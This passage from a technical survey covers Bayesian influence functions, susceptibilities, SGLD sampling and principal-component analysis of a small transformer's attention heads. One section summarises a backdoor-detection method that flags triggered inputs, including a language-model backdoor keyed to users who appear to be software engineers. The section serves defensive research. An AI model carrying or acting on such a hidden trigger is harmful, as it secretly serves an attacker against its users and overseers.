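where H_q and Hᵢ are the Hessians of the query's loss and the example's loss. A linear term and a quadratic term have no covariance under a symmetric bell curve. Because H grows in proportion to the number of examples, the leading term shrinks like 1/n and the curvature term like 1/n². Cubic terms can contribute at the order of 1/n² as well.

The expansion shows that the BIF agrees with the classical formula where that formula is valid, but not that the two agree for neural networks. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the bell-curve approximation fails there for the same reason the inverse Hessian does.

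### Two worked examples

Take a model with a single weight w and two training examples, with losses ℓ₁ = (w − 1)²/2 and ℓ₂ = (w + 1)²/2. The total loss is w² + 1, which is lowest at w = 0. At that point the Hessian H is 2, the slope of ℓ₁ is −1 and the slope of ℓ₂ is 1. The classical influence of the first example on the second is −(1)(1/2)(−1) = 1/2. It is positive because the two losses are lowest at opposite values of w, 1 and −1.

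For the BIF, use a flat prior. The posterior is proportional to exp(−w²), a bell curve in which w has variance 1/2 and w² also has variance 1/2. Then

Cov[ℓ₁, ℓ₂] = ¼ Cov[w² − 2w, w² + 2w] = ¼ (Var(w²) − 4 Var(w)) = ¼ (1/2 − 2) = −3/8

so the BIF is 3/8. The curvature term accounts for the whole gap, since −½ × 1 × ½ × 1 × ½ = −1/8. Extra weight on the first example moves the centre of the posterior towards 1, which raises the average of ℓ₂ at a rate of 1/2. It also makes the posterior narrower, which lowers that average at a rate of 1/8. The classical formula includes only the first effect. With 100 copies of each example, a single copy of the first has a classical influence of 0.005 on the second, and the curvature term is only −0.0000125.

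Suppose each of n examples has the loss w⁴. At the minimum, w = 0, every gradient and the Hessian are zero, so the classical formula is undefined. With any amount of damping it gives zero, and the curvature term is also zero. But under the posterior proportional to exp(−nw⁴), w⁴ follows a gamma distribution with shape 1/4 and rate n, which has variance 1/(4n²). The BIF of any example on any other is therefore −1/(4n²). The shape parameter is also the local learning coefficient of w⁴, so the influence depends directly on the geometry of the singular minimum.

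This value assumes a flat prior. If the pull towards the checkpoint is so strong that γ² is much larger than n, the BIF is instead close to −96/γ⁴ and hardly depends on the number of examples. So the strength of localization is part of the definition of a local BIF, and changing it can change the BIF's value.

It is debatable whether the classical formula misses anything in the quartic case. Extra weight on an example leaves the minimum at w = 0, so training that reached the minimum exactly would give the same network as before. The BIF is negative only because the posterior tightens. That tightening matters if training ends at a random point near the minimum, as it might with noisy gradient steps. Kreer and colleagues expect the BIF to predict retraining to the extent that stochastic gradient methods approximate Bayesian inference.

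### Comparison with susceptibilities

The BIF and the per-token susceptibility are covariances under closely related posteriors, and the main difference is in the observable.

| | Bayesian influence function | Per-token susceptibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observable | loss on a query | rise in the overall loss when one component's weights move |
| Change in the data | one training example gets more weight and the others keep theirs | one token in one context becomes more frequent and everything else becomes rarer |
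| Covariance | −Cov[ℓ_q, ℓᵢ] | −Cov[f_C, ℓ_xy − L] |
| Normalization | none, or rescaling to a correlation | division by nβ, then standardization for each component |
| Question | Does this example help or hurt this query? | Does this component support or oppose this continuation? |

If the posterior has an inverse temperature β other than 1, the derivative with respect to ρᵢ is −β times the covariance. Elliott and Murfet keep this factor in their definition of the BIF, while Kreer and colleagues leave it out. The factor is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect any ranking.

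Subtracting L has a larger effect. A susceptibility describes a shift in the mix of data, whereas raising one ρᵢ also increases the total amount of data. In the quartic example every loss equals the average loss, so subtracting the average makes the response to a shift in the mix zero, although the BIF is negative. More generally, the BIFs over all pairs of training examples sum to −Var(S), which is never positive, so raw influences lean towards "helpful". Elliott and Murfet show that the subtraction makes no difference when the changes in the weights ρᵢ sum to zero, for example when a researcher moves weight from one document to another.

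Raw covariances also tend to be larger in magnitude for examples whose losses fluctuate a lot, so Kreer and colleagues often divide the covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses, which gives a correlation between −1 and 1. They show it without the minus sign, so a positive correlation in their figures corresponds to a negative, helpful influence.

A table of Bayesian influence functions has examples on one side and queries on the other, with no reference to parts of the network. A large entry indicates that the losses on two texts depend on the weights in similar ways, but it doesn't show which attention heads are responsible.

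### Predicting the results of retraining

The most direct way to check an influence score is to retrain the model. Kreer and colleagues do this with the linear datamodelling score (LDS). They train a model on each of 100 random subsets of the data, rather than leaving out one example at a time, and measure its loss on every query. The prediction for each query is the sum of the influences of the subset's examples on it. The LDS is the average rank correlation between predicted and measured losses, so 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. In their formula, each correlation is computed across the queries for one subset. The score therefore measures how well the influences predict which queries have a high loss, and only indirectly how well they predict which subset is best for a given query.

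They compare the BIF with three approximations to the classical formula. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, handles each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of the Hessian by a product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection and corrects for curvature in the compressed space. Gradient similarity, or GradSim, ignores curvature and takes the inner product of the two gradients.

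The first test used ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million parameters, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The training set had 47,500 images, and the 10,000 test images served as queries. Kreer and colleagues varied how many images they computed influences for and what share of those they retrained on, and ran the procedure with five random seeds. The BIF and EK-FAC performed about equally well. EK-FAC was slightly ahead on larger sets, within the margin of error, and the BIF was slightly ahead on smaller ones. Both consistently beat GradSim and TRAK, though TRAK would probably have done better if it had been averaged over several trained models instead of using one.

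The BIF's small advantage on small sets might come from its sensitivity to higher-order terms, but Kreer and colleagues can't rule out other explanations, such as errors in EK-FAC's approximation of the Hessian.

The scores also varied substantially from seed to seed, while the BIF and EK-FAC stayed close to each other within each seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples. The design of the test may contribute. The smallest subsets had about 475 images, so the test used a linear approximation around a model trained on 47,500 images to predict the effect of removing 99% of them. The original model also trained for eight passes through the data, and the retrained models for one. Because the BIF and EK-FAC are calculated so differently, their agreement is good evidence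 that they estimate nearly the same quantity, but weaker evidence that this quantity predicts the effect of retraining.

The second test used a language model, and the BIF did worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a public 14-million-parameter model, on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences, then predicted the loss on 256 other sequences.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
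| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

EK-FAC's score is low, and the BIF's is half as high. The BIF's score is also the best result from a wide search over sampler settings, so a single untuned run would probably score lower.

Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling from a language model's posterior, and the expansion above gives this explanation some support. With their settings, the pull towards the checkpoint outweighs the curvature in every direction where the average loss has a second derivative below about 60. In those directions the leading term of the BIF is nearly the plain product of gradients, so a well-estimated BIF should have scored about as well as GradSim. The sampler also moved only the attention weights in this experiment, so the BIF left out any influence that passes through the rest of the network,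 which may also explain the gap.

### How far to trust influence scores in language models

EK-FAC is the standard the BIF is meant to match, but it has its own problems in language models. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three classical approximations, including a close relative of EK-FAC, on GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a property, such as sentences with reflexive pronouns like "himself", and trained one model with those sentences and one without. Comparing the two models confirmed which sentences the property had been learned from, so they could check whether the influence scores identified those sentences. On average the top-scoring examples were relevant to the query, but many did not contain the property.

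In earlier tests on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among EK-FAC's top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases. Earlier work also found that TrackStar, a refinement of TRAK, was worse than ordinary keyword search at finding text that states a fact.

Luo and colleagues tested whether influence scores can guide changes to the training data. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to find the examples that most affected abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no answer. They then trained again after either deleting these examples, which made up 2.5% of the data, or doubling their weight. The effects were unstable, no better than the unmodified baseline and sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the responses in the selected examples did move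 abstention in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting those in randomly chosen examples.

The scores therefore identified useful examples but didn't reliably predict the effect of reweighting them, which is what an influence function formally estimates. A BIF is also a derivative at the examples' current weights, so it may have the same problem.

### Speed

On ResNet-9, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF. On the largest Pythia models tested, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the BIF was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. EK-FAC slows down more as models grow because it has to fit its approximate Hessian before it can score anything, and the compute needed for this step grows with the cube of a layer's width. For Pythia-2.8B, the fitted matrices took up 41 GiB on disk. The BIF has no fitting step, but every draw from the posterior requires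 a forward pass over all the examples and queries.

The BIF's advantage thus depends on having few texts to compare. In the Pythia benchmark, Kreer and colleagues scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries with 2,000 draws, which took 836,000 sequence evaluations. Searching a million training sequences this way would take two billion. EK-FAC can reuse one fit for many queries, so it remains the better choice for large searches. The timings also leave out the search for good sampler settings, which Kreer and colleagues say can account for most of the total computation.

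These larger models were not retrained because that would have taken too much compute, so nobody has measured the BIF's accuracy in the setting where it is fastest. In the one language-model test that included retraining, the BIF was the least accurate of the three methods.

### Pairs of tokens and pairs of images

The BIF has a clearer advantage for measuring influence between single tokens. The losses recorded at each draw are separate for each position, so the same samples give the influence of every training token on every query token. With EK-FAC, researchers normally measure the effect of a training token on the whole query. Splitting the query by token would need a separate gradient for each query token, which takes too much memory or time.

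In Pythia-2.8B, some of the strongest correlations paired "She" with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals", "motives" and the start of "Maximizing". A method that only matched spelling would miss these pairs. These pairs are selected illustrations, so they don't show how often the top match is meaningful.

The results were harder to interpret for whole passages. Kreer and colleagues looked for the training sequences with the most influence on a chatbot's answer about its objective function. Neither method found sequences with an obvious connection to the answer. Much of the BIF came from overlapping tokens, such as full stops in both texts, or pairs like "service" and "serving" and "my" and "myself". Earlier work with EK-FAC also found that such overlap dominates in small models.

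For Inception-v1, an image classifier, the BIF and EK-FAC identified the same training image as most influential for three of the four queries shown. But they sometimes gave an image's influence opposite signs. For a picture of a lemon, oranges were helpful according to the BIF and harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different scales, because oranges help the model recognise fruit but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. They also found few strongly harmful images with the BIF and suspect that their sampler settings were too coarse to pick up the finer distinction. The BIF's general tendency towards helpful influences may be another reason.

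### Attribution across many training runs

Training the same network twice on the same data gives two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore define influence as the change in the whole distribution of trained models when an example is removed. One can measure the change in the average prediction, in its variance, or in the overall shape of the distribution. In a small regression problem, removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. A different example had the largest effect on the average.

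Kreer and colleagues describe the BIF as a special case that measures the change in the query's average loss, using the local posterior instead of the distribution over training runs. It can therefore miss an example that mainly affects the spread of that loss. The local posterior also stays near one checkpoint, whereas separate training runs may end far apart.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a new justification for the classical formula. Unrolled differentiation computes influence by tracing the effect of a change in one example's weight through every training step. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the influence computed this way approaches the classical influence function when training is long enough, even if the loss is not convex. This may help explain why the classical formula often works better for neural networks than its original derivation would suggest.

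### Detecting unusual mechanisms

The covariance of two losses is meaningful even if neither text was in the training data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses this covariance to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave as an attacker has chosen. The method samples weights around the trained model and records the loss on a small set of trusted inputs for each sample. For each new input, it records the loss on the model's own answer, since the correct answer is unknown. The model should process a normal input with some of the same mechanisms it uses for some of the trusted ones, so the losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation may indicate that the input has triggered a backdoor.

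Keenan and colleagues scored each method on BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with known backdoors, by how far it blocks the attack without reducing accuracy on clean images. A perfect defence scores 1 and one that does nothing scores 0.5. When attackers had altered 5% of the training data, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing method. With only 0.1% of the data altered, the gap was smaller, at 0.63 against 0.59. The simplest version, which averages plain correlations over the trusted set, reached 0.89 at the 5% level. For their own method and competing detectors, they chose the detection threshold that gave the best score, which a defender could not do in advance.

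In language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, the detector rated a triggered input as more anomalous than a normal one with a probability of at least 0.98 in every test. One backdoor was active only if a user's biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. On that backdoor, the detector reached 0.982, while the best method based on the network's internal activations reached 0.761. The detector needs much more computation than those methods, which usually need one forward pass per input. It also requires examples that the model is known to handle in the normal way.

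These results support a more modest use of the BIF than predicting the effects of retraining. The detector works as long as the correlations separate inputs that rely on different mechanisms, even if the exact correlation values are poor estimates of how the model would respond to new training data.

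## Estimating the covariances around one trained model

Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions are both covariances, and estimating them requires samples from the local posterior. Researchers can't draw these samples directly for a network with millions of weights, so they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise, and record how the losses change along the way.

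### From a checkpoint to a covariance

The sampler starts at the trained weights w₀. At each step, it computes the loss L_m on a small random batch of training texts and updates the weights:

w_(t+1) = w_t − (ε/2) · [nβ∇L_m(w_t) + γ(w_t − w₀)] + √ε · η_t

Here ε is the step size and η_t is a vector of independent random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The gradient term lowers the loss, the γ term pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, and the noise pushes them in a random direction. The noise keeps the weights moving instead of settling at a nearby minimum. For small steps and long runs, the time they spend in a region should be roughly proportional to its probability under the local posterior.

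At regular intervals, the researcher takes the chain's current weights as a draw, runs the network with them on every text of interest, and stores the losses. For a BIF, these are the losses on the examples and the queries. For the susceptibility of an attention head, the chain moves only that head's weights, and the researcher stores the overall loss and the loss on each token. The researcher then repeats the whole run from w₀ with new random numbers to produce each additional chain.

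To combine the chains, Baker and colleagues compute an estimate from each one and average the results, whereas Kreer and colleagues pool all the draws and compute a single covariance. Averaging leaves out differences between the chains' mean losses, so it tends to underestimate covariances when the chains are short.

Each chain starts at the trained checkpoint, where the loss is unusually low compared with typical draws around it. As the weights move away, the losses on most texts rise together, which looks like a positive covariance even between unrelated texts. The usual remedy is to discard the first steps, called the burn-in. For example, *Interpretability for Turing Machines* uses four chains of 3,000 steps each, after a burn-in of 500 steps.

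### What each setting changes

The table gives the published settings for the three-million-parameter transformer and for three Pythia models.

| Setting | 3M transformer | Pythia-14M | Pythia-410M and 1.4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Localization strength γ | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Inverse temperature nβ | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Step size ε | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Chains | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Draws | 200 for datasets, 100 per token | 100 | 100 |
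| Batch size | 64 for datasets, 16 per token | 16 | 16 |

Localization strength and inverse temperature determine the distribution itself. In a direction where the loss has second derivative h, the posterior variance is about 1/(nβh + γ). The loss and the pull towards the checkpoint matter equally when h = γ/nβ. This value is 10 for the small transformer, 100 for Pythia-14M and 30 for the two larger models. In flatter directions, how far the weights move depends mostly on the pull. At h = 1, lowering nβ from 30 to 3 increases the variance by only 9%.

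The step size affects how accurately the chain reproduces this distribution. In a direction where the small transformer's loss is completely flat, each step removes a fraction εγ/2 = 0.15 of the displacement and adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.001, or 0.032. The chain's standard deviation settles at 0.060. The exact value is 1/√300, or 0.058, so the chain's variance is 8% too large. It is 18% too large where h = 10, and above about h = 123 each step overshoots by more than the last and the chain diverges. A smaller step reduces these errors, but the chain then needs more steps to explore the same region.

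More draws reduce random error, but by less than if they were independent, because successive draws resemble each other. In the flat direction, each step keeps 85% of the previous displacement. If every step counts as a draw, 200 draws from one chain determine the variance about as well as 32 independent draws, and four such chains do about as well as 130. With 130 independent draws, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses would typically be off by about 0.09. Gordon and colleagues take 55 to 200 steps between draws, depending on the model, so that successive draws are less alike.

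Their sampler also rescales the steps with RMSProp, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with steep gradients move in smaller steps. Their step size is therefore not directly comparable to the one for the small transformer, which Baker and colleagues sampled without RMSProp.

Researchers choose the settings partly by eye. The usual check, described in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, is to plot the loss against the sampling step and look for a stable, converged curve. The standard error is calculated from the spread between chains, so it reflects random error but not any bias that all the chains share. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood, and Kreer and colleagues say the same about the choice of β and γ for the BIF.

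### What it costs

Baker and colleagues estimate that the computing time for one checkpoint grows in proportion to

mC(T + kF)

where m is the number of components, C the number of draws (in the hundreds), T the time for one training step, k the number of probe datasets and F the time for a forward pass. The factor m is there because every component needs its own chains, whereas a table of BIFs needs only one set. The formula also assumes one step per draw. If a sampler takes 160 steps between draws, as for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, T has to be multiplied by 160. Four chains of 100 draws for each of the 384 heads then require about 24.6 million gradient steps.

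Baker and colleagues report costs of around $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B to cover all 384 heads at a single checkpoint, or about $5 and $13 per head. They expect a subset of the heads would often be enough, and see no obstacle to scaling to models with 10 billion parameters. *Patterning in Practice* has since applied SGLD to Gemma 2 9B.

According to Baker and colleagues, analysing a series of checkpoints typically takes about as much compute as training the model. But for their own small transformer, the dataset susceptibilities at 29 checkpoints took about 200 GPU-hours, compared with about six for training. The per-token values took another 200 GPU-hours for a single checkpoint, because every draw required computing the loss on 160 contexts from each dataset.

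### Two posteriors in one estimate

Estimating a head's susceptibility also requires a chain that moves all of the network's weights, because the Dirac delta in the component observable f_C restricts only the averages that contain f_C.

Let g be the token's relative loss, ℓ_xy − L. With ⟨ ⟩_C for averages over the head's weights alone and ⟨ ⟩_full for averages over all the weights, the estimator is

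χ_C = −⟨f_C · g⟩_C + ⟨f_C⟩_C · ⟨g⟩_full

Adding and subtracting ⟨f_C⟩_C · ⟨g⟩_C splits this into two parts:

χ_C = −Cov_C[f_C, g] + ⟨f_C⟩_C · (⟨g⟩_full − ⟨g⟩_C)

This decomposition is exact because it only rearranges the estimator. The first part is the negative of the covariance within the head's own posterior, which is what one would expect a head's susceptibility to measure.

The second part describes how a shift in the data changes the posterior density at the trained values of all the other weights, which depends on how tightly the data constrain the rest of the network. This density appears because the delta makes the average of the component observable the product of the density and the average of f_C with those weights fixed. A shift in the data can change either factor, and the covariance describes the change in the head's average of f_C.

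A small model shows how large the second part can become. Suppose the head is a single weight v, there are ten other weights, and the overall loss is half the sum of all eleven squared weights. With nβ = 30 and a flat prior, every weight has a variance of 1/30 and the head's mean loss increase, ⟨f_C⟩_C, is 1/60. Take a token whose loss rises as much as the average loss when v moves, but three times as much when any other weight moves. The covariance within the head's posterior is zero. The token's average relative loss is 10 × 1/30, or 0.33, under the full posterior and zero under the restricted one. The susceptibility is therefore 0.33/60, or about +0.0056.

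The sign of this susceptibility would usually be read to mean that the head suppresses the token, but v affects this token exactly as much as an average one. If the token's loss instead rose three times as fast as the average token's in v, and at the average rate in the other weights, the susceptibility would be −0.0011. The misleading value is five times larger in magnitude and grows with the number of weights outside the head.

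The second part can also shift the susceptibilities of all heads in the same direction, because they share the term ⟨g⟩_full and ⟨f_C⟩_C is normally positive. Moving one head's weights usually changes a token's relative loss much less than moving the whole network does, so the sign of the difference depends mostly on the token. If moving the whole network raises the token's loss more than average, its susceptibility shifts upward for every head. Random error in ⟨g⟩_full also shifts all heads in the same direction if their estimates use the same full chains.

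Standardizing each head's values doesn't remove this shift. The second part already averages to zero over the training distribution, so subtracting the mean leaves it in place, and dividing by the standard deviation only rescales it. Subtracting each token's mean across heads, as Gordon and colleagues do, removes the shift completely if it has the same size in every head after standardization, and partly if it doesn't. In the small transformer results computed without this extra step, a pattern shared by all heads could reflect a common response to the data or come from the full posterior.

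Later work has mostly kept the estimator. Gordon and colleagues follow the procedure of Baker and colleagues, with a different sampler and settings for larger models. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same covariance definition. Elliott and Murfet write the estimator with both chains and call it a hybrid covariance. They say that both posteriors are necessary because of the delta, which is true of the observable as defined. But one could also define the response with the other weights fixed throughout. This would leave only the covariance within the head's posterior, which can be computed from the restricted chains alone. Comparing the two versions would therefore take little extra compute, and would show how much of the similarity between heads comes from the part that the second definition leaves out.

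### How accurate the sampler is

Standard proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from some point. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that this assumption fails for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row. The loss of an N-layer network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly. The basic SGLD algorithm is known to diverge for some losses of this kind.

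For the loss w⁴ with the small transformer's settings, a chain more than about 5.5 from the minimum diverges, because each step overshoots to a point even farther away on the other side. The pull towards the checkpoint can't prevent this, because it grows only in proportion to the distance. However, typical displacements in this example are about 0.06, so a chain would practically never get that far. This may partly explain why local sampling works at all, but Hitchcock and Hoogland regard its success as unexplained. For them, a central open question is what determines the region that a chain effectively explores.

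The samplers are not guaranteed to be accurate, so five of them were tested on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, for which theory gives the exact LLC. Every sampler had some step size at which its estimates were close to the true value on average. For plain SGLD, though, a significant fraction of the runs diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. SGLD with RMSProp was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and its estimates more often ranked the networks in the correct order.

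The errors also depended on how degenerate the minimum was. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate minima but was accurate at less degenerate ones. The RMSProp version overestimated the LLC at the less degenerate minima, with a smaller spread. A comparison between two heads or two checkpoints could therefore be inaccurate if one lies in a more degenerate part of the loss landscape than the other.

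Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated the LLCs of attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on the Pile. No true values were available for comparison, but the RMSProp version gave consistent curves over training and plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. This is a concern for the small transformer's susceptibilities, which were estimated with plain SGLD. However, Baker and colleagues found the same main separation between heads in four independently trained models, which random sampling error alone would be unlikely to produce.

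Covariances can be more sensitive to the finite step size than the average loss that the benchmark checks. Where h = 10, the finite step makes the variance of a weight 18% too large. The average of a quadratic loss is also 18% too large, but the covariance between two quadratic losses is 38% too large because it is proportional to the square of the variance. Standardization removes this error if all of a head's values are off by the same factor, but it doesn't help if different tokens depend on directions with different curvature.

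Two other papers point to the same kinds of bias. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) concludes that LLC estimates from SGLD are probably biased by an amount that depends on the step size, even with unlimited sampling. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) considers the extra noise from random variation between batches, which adds to the error in SGLD's covariances. It also proposes a sampler whose covariance error from this source is never larger than SGLD's. Larger batches reduce this noise, so the small transformer's per-token values, with batches of 16, are more exposed to it than its dataset values, with batches of 64.

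### Does it matter that training is not Bayesian?

A more basic objection is that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produces one network by following a path from a random start, rather than drawing networks from a posterior. So even with a perfect sampler, a theory of how posteriors respond to data may explain little about trained networks.

SGD and the Bayesian posterior do agree to some extent. In 2021, Chris Mingard, Joar Skalse and colleagues compared how often SGD arrives at a particular function, meaning a particular set of predictions on test data, with that function's probability under a Bayesian posterior, and found a strong correlation. But this result concerns the predictions of many separately trained networks. It does not show that the weights around one checkpoint follow the local posterior, or that training on shifted data would change those weights in the same way it changes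 the posterior.

Baker and colleagues reply instead that they use the local posterior to examine one checkpoint, without assuming that training sampled from any posterior. The local posterior describes how losses change together when the weights move slightly, and this is a property of the network however it was trained.

The settings fit this reply better than they fit a Bayesian interpretation. If each of the small transformer's 5 million training contexts counts as one sample, the ordinary Bayesian posterior has an nβ of 5 million, whereas Baker and colleagues use 30. The resulting distribution is not a plausible description of what the data imply about the weights, but it can still be a useful set of disturbances.

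However, if the local posterior is only a probe, a susceptibility measures how that probe responds to a change in the data, and whether SGD would respond the same way has to be tested. The BIF's weak result on Pythia-14M shows that the agreement can be poor. In that case, Watanabe's results on where a posterior concentrates in weight space also no longer explain why training ended at this checkpoint, or why it passed through stages on the way.

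The correct value also becomes harder to define. Elliott and Murfet cite a proof that the empirical susceptibility approaches the population one as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero, but a fixed nβ of 30 is not close to that limit. Changing γ or nβ changes the quantity being measured as well as the error, so a finding is more convincing if it holds over a range of settings. The draws also have to stay close enough to the checkpoint to describe the same model, but in November 2026 researchers found that they can leave the region where the model's predictions are preserved.

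## The response matrix of a small transformer during and after training

Nobody knows the true susceptibilities of a transformer, but researchers can check whether the estimates reveal structure that other methods have already found. The three-million-parameter transformer suits this test because Wang and colleagues had already identified its induction circuit in their 2024 study of its attention heads. They used attention patterns and ablations, neither of which involves sampling from a posterior.

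### Structural inference

Baker and colleagues use the term "structural inference" for trying to discover a network's internal structure from its response matrix. They take their definition of structure from condensed matter physics, where structure is whatever causes the patterns in a material's responses to outside disturbances. Biologists reason similarly when they expose cells to different drugs and group the genes whose activity rises and falls together.

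In the main analysis, each row of the matrix is a token in its context and each column is an attention head. Baker and colleagues standardize each column, then apply principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are called principal components, where "component" does not mean a part of the network. Each token has a score on each principal component, and each head has a loading. Tokens with extreme scores suggest a pattern in the data, and heads with large loadings of the same sign are candidates for a group that works together.

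A small invented example shows how to read the result. Suppose a layer has four heads, A to D, and three tokens have these susceptibilities:

| Token | Heads A and B | Heads C and D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| last token of a word | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| second token of a repeated pair | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| first token of a word | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The first principal component is the average over the four heads. It accounts for 98.7% of the variance and separates the first token of a word from the other two tokens. The second accounts for the remaining 1.3% and separates the end of a word from the repeated pair. Its loadings divide the heads into two groups, positive for A and B and negative for C and D, although all four heads respond to any given token with the same sign. On the repeated pair, the responses of A and B are positive but smaller than those of C and D.

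### Patterns in the data as modes

Why should the directions of greatest variance correspond to anything real? Baker and colleagues motivate the method with a theory of data patterns from Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. Imagine a table with a column for every context x and a row for every continuation y, filled with the true probabilities q(y|x). A singular value decomposition, which weights contexts by their frequency, writes this table as a sum of simple patterns:

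q(y|x) = Σ s_α · v_α(x) · u_α(y)

Each pattern α is a mode. The number s_α is its strength, v_α(x) describes how strongly it is present in context x, and u_α(y) describes which continuations it makes more or less likely.

Suppose there are only two contexts, equally common, both ending in a full stop. One is followed by a capitalized word 80% of the time and a line break 20% of the time, and the other has the reverse proportions. The stronger mode, with s = 0.71, gives each continuation a probability of 0.5 in both contexts. The weaker mode, with s = 0.42, adds 0.3 to the likelier continuation in each context and subtracts 0.3 from the other. The first mode represents what the contexts have in common, and the second represents how they differ. Gordon and colleagues use a similar example.

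In the simplest case, a context x is always followed by y, and y never occurs anywhere else. The pair then forms a mode whose strength is the square root of the pair's frequency. Real text has looser versions of this pattern. Chen and Murfet decomposed a table of observed probabilities from the Pile and found a mode in which "to" follows "in response", "in order" and "were subjected", and another in which a closing bracket follows "(ii" and "(v". They did not weight the contexts by frequency in this calculation, so these examples only indicate what the modes defined by their theory would look like.

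A shift in the data that changes only the next-token probabilities is a sum of changes to modes. More precisely, it is a sum over pairs (α, γ), because a shift can combine the contexts of one mode with the continuations of another. Covariance is linear, so the susceptibility of head j to data shift d is a sum too:

χ_dj = Σ c_d,αγ · χ_αγ,j, or in matrix form X = CP

The matrix C depends only on the data and contains the amount by which each data shift changes each pair of modes. The matrix P contains each head's response to each pair. In the example with two contexts, a shift from 80% to 90% in both contexts changes only the weaker mode, so its row of X would be a multiple of the heads' responses to that mode. Gordon and colleagues derive a version for single tokens, in which χ_xy is also a weighted sum of the mode responses, minus a constant for each head. The weights measure how much each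 pair of modes accounts for y following x, so two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar rows in the response matrix.

Nobody can compute C or P for real language, so Baker and colleagues factorize the measured X and hope to recover the modes, though the theory guarantees blends of them at most. Many pairs of matrices have the same product X, and PCA selects one pair by finding orthogonal directions that maximize variance, a criterion unrelated to language. A layer with eight heads also has at most eight principal components, far fewer than the number of modes in text. Finally, a shift towards GitHub changes which contexts occur as well as what follows them, so the equation for data shifts doesn't strictly apply to whole datasets.

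Chen and Murfet prove that if the model's gradients hardly depend on the weaker modes of the data, SGLD follows nearly the same path when those modes are removed. An estimated LLC then describes a simplified version of the data distribution, and nβ affects how much detail that version includes. Their theorem also requires a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss can change. With the small transformer's settings, the second derivative of the loss would have to stay below 10 in every direction, which is a demanding condition. Still, a pattern may be missing from the response matrix because the sampler is insensitive to it.

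### The component shared by all heads

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which include code, legal opinions, patents, emails and scientific abstracts, and analysed the two layers separately. To interpret a principal component, they counted how many of the tokens with the largest scores fit each of six patterns.

| Pattern | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Word start | a single token consisting of a space and letters |
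| Word part | letters that do not end a word |
| Word end | letters followed by a space, a bracket or punctuation |
| Induction pattern | the second token of a pair that occurred earlier in the context and is otherwise uncommon |
| Spacing | spaces, tabs and line breaks |
| Right delimiter | closing brackets, alone or in combinations such as ");" |

A pair counts as uncommon if its second token follows its first at most 5% of the time in general. This rule excludes repetitions that a model could predict without using the earlier occurrence.

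The first three principal components were as follows.

| | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Main contrast in the data | Heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | word ends, induction patterns and right delimiters against word starts and spaces | all alike |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | word ends against induction patterns | induction circuit against the rest |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | right delimiters, with other patterns | partly the bracket heads |

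The first principal component has similar loadings on every head, so it is close to an average over heads. If the loadings were exactly equal, its share of the variance would imply an average correlation of about 0.95 between heads in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1. A single susceptibility therefore contains much more information about the token than about the head. For example, the last piece of "wavelength" in patents is among the most positive tokens for heads 0:2, 1:2 and 1:4, and the "://" of a web address in legal opinions is among the most positive for 0:6, 1:4 and 1:5.

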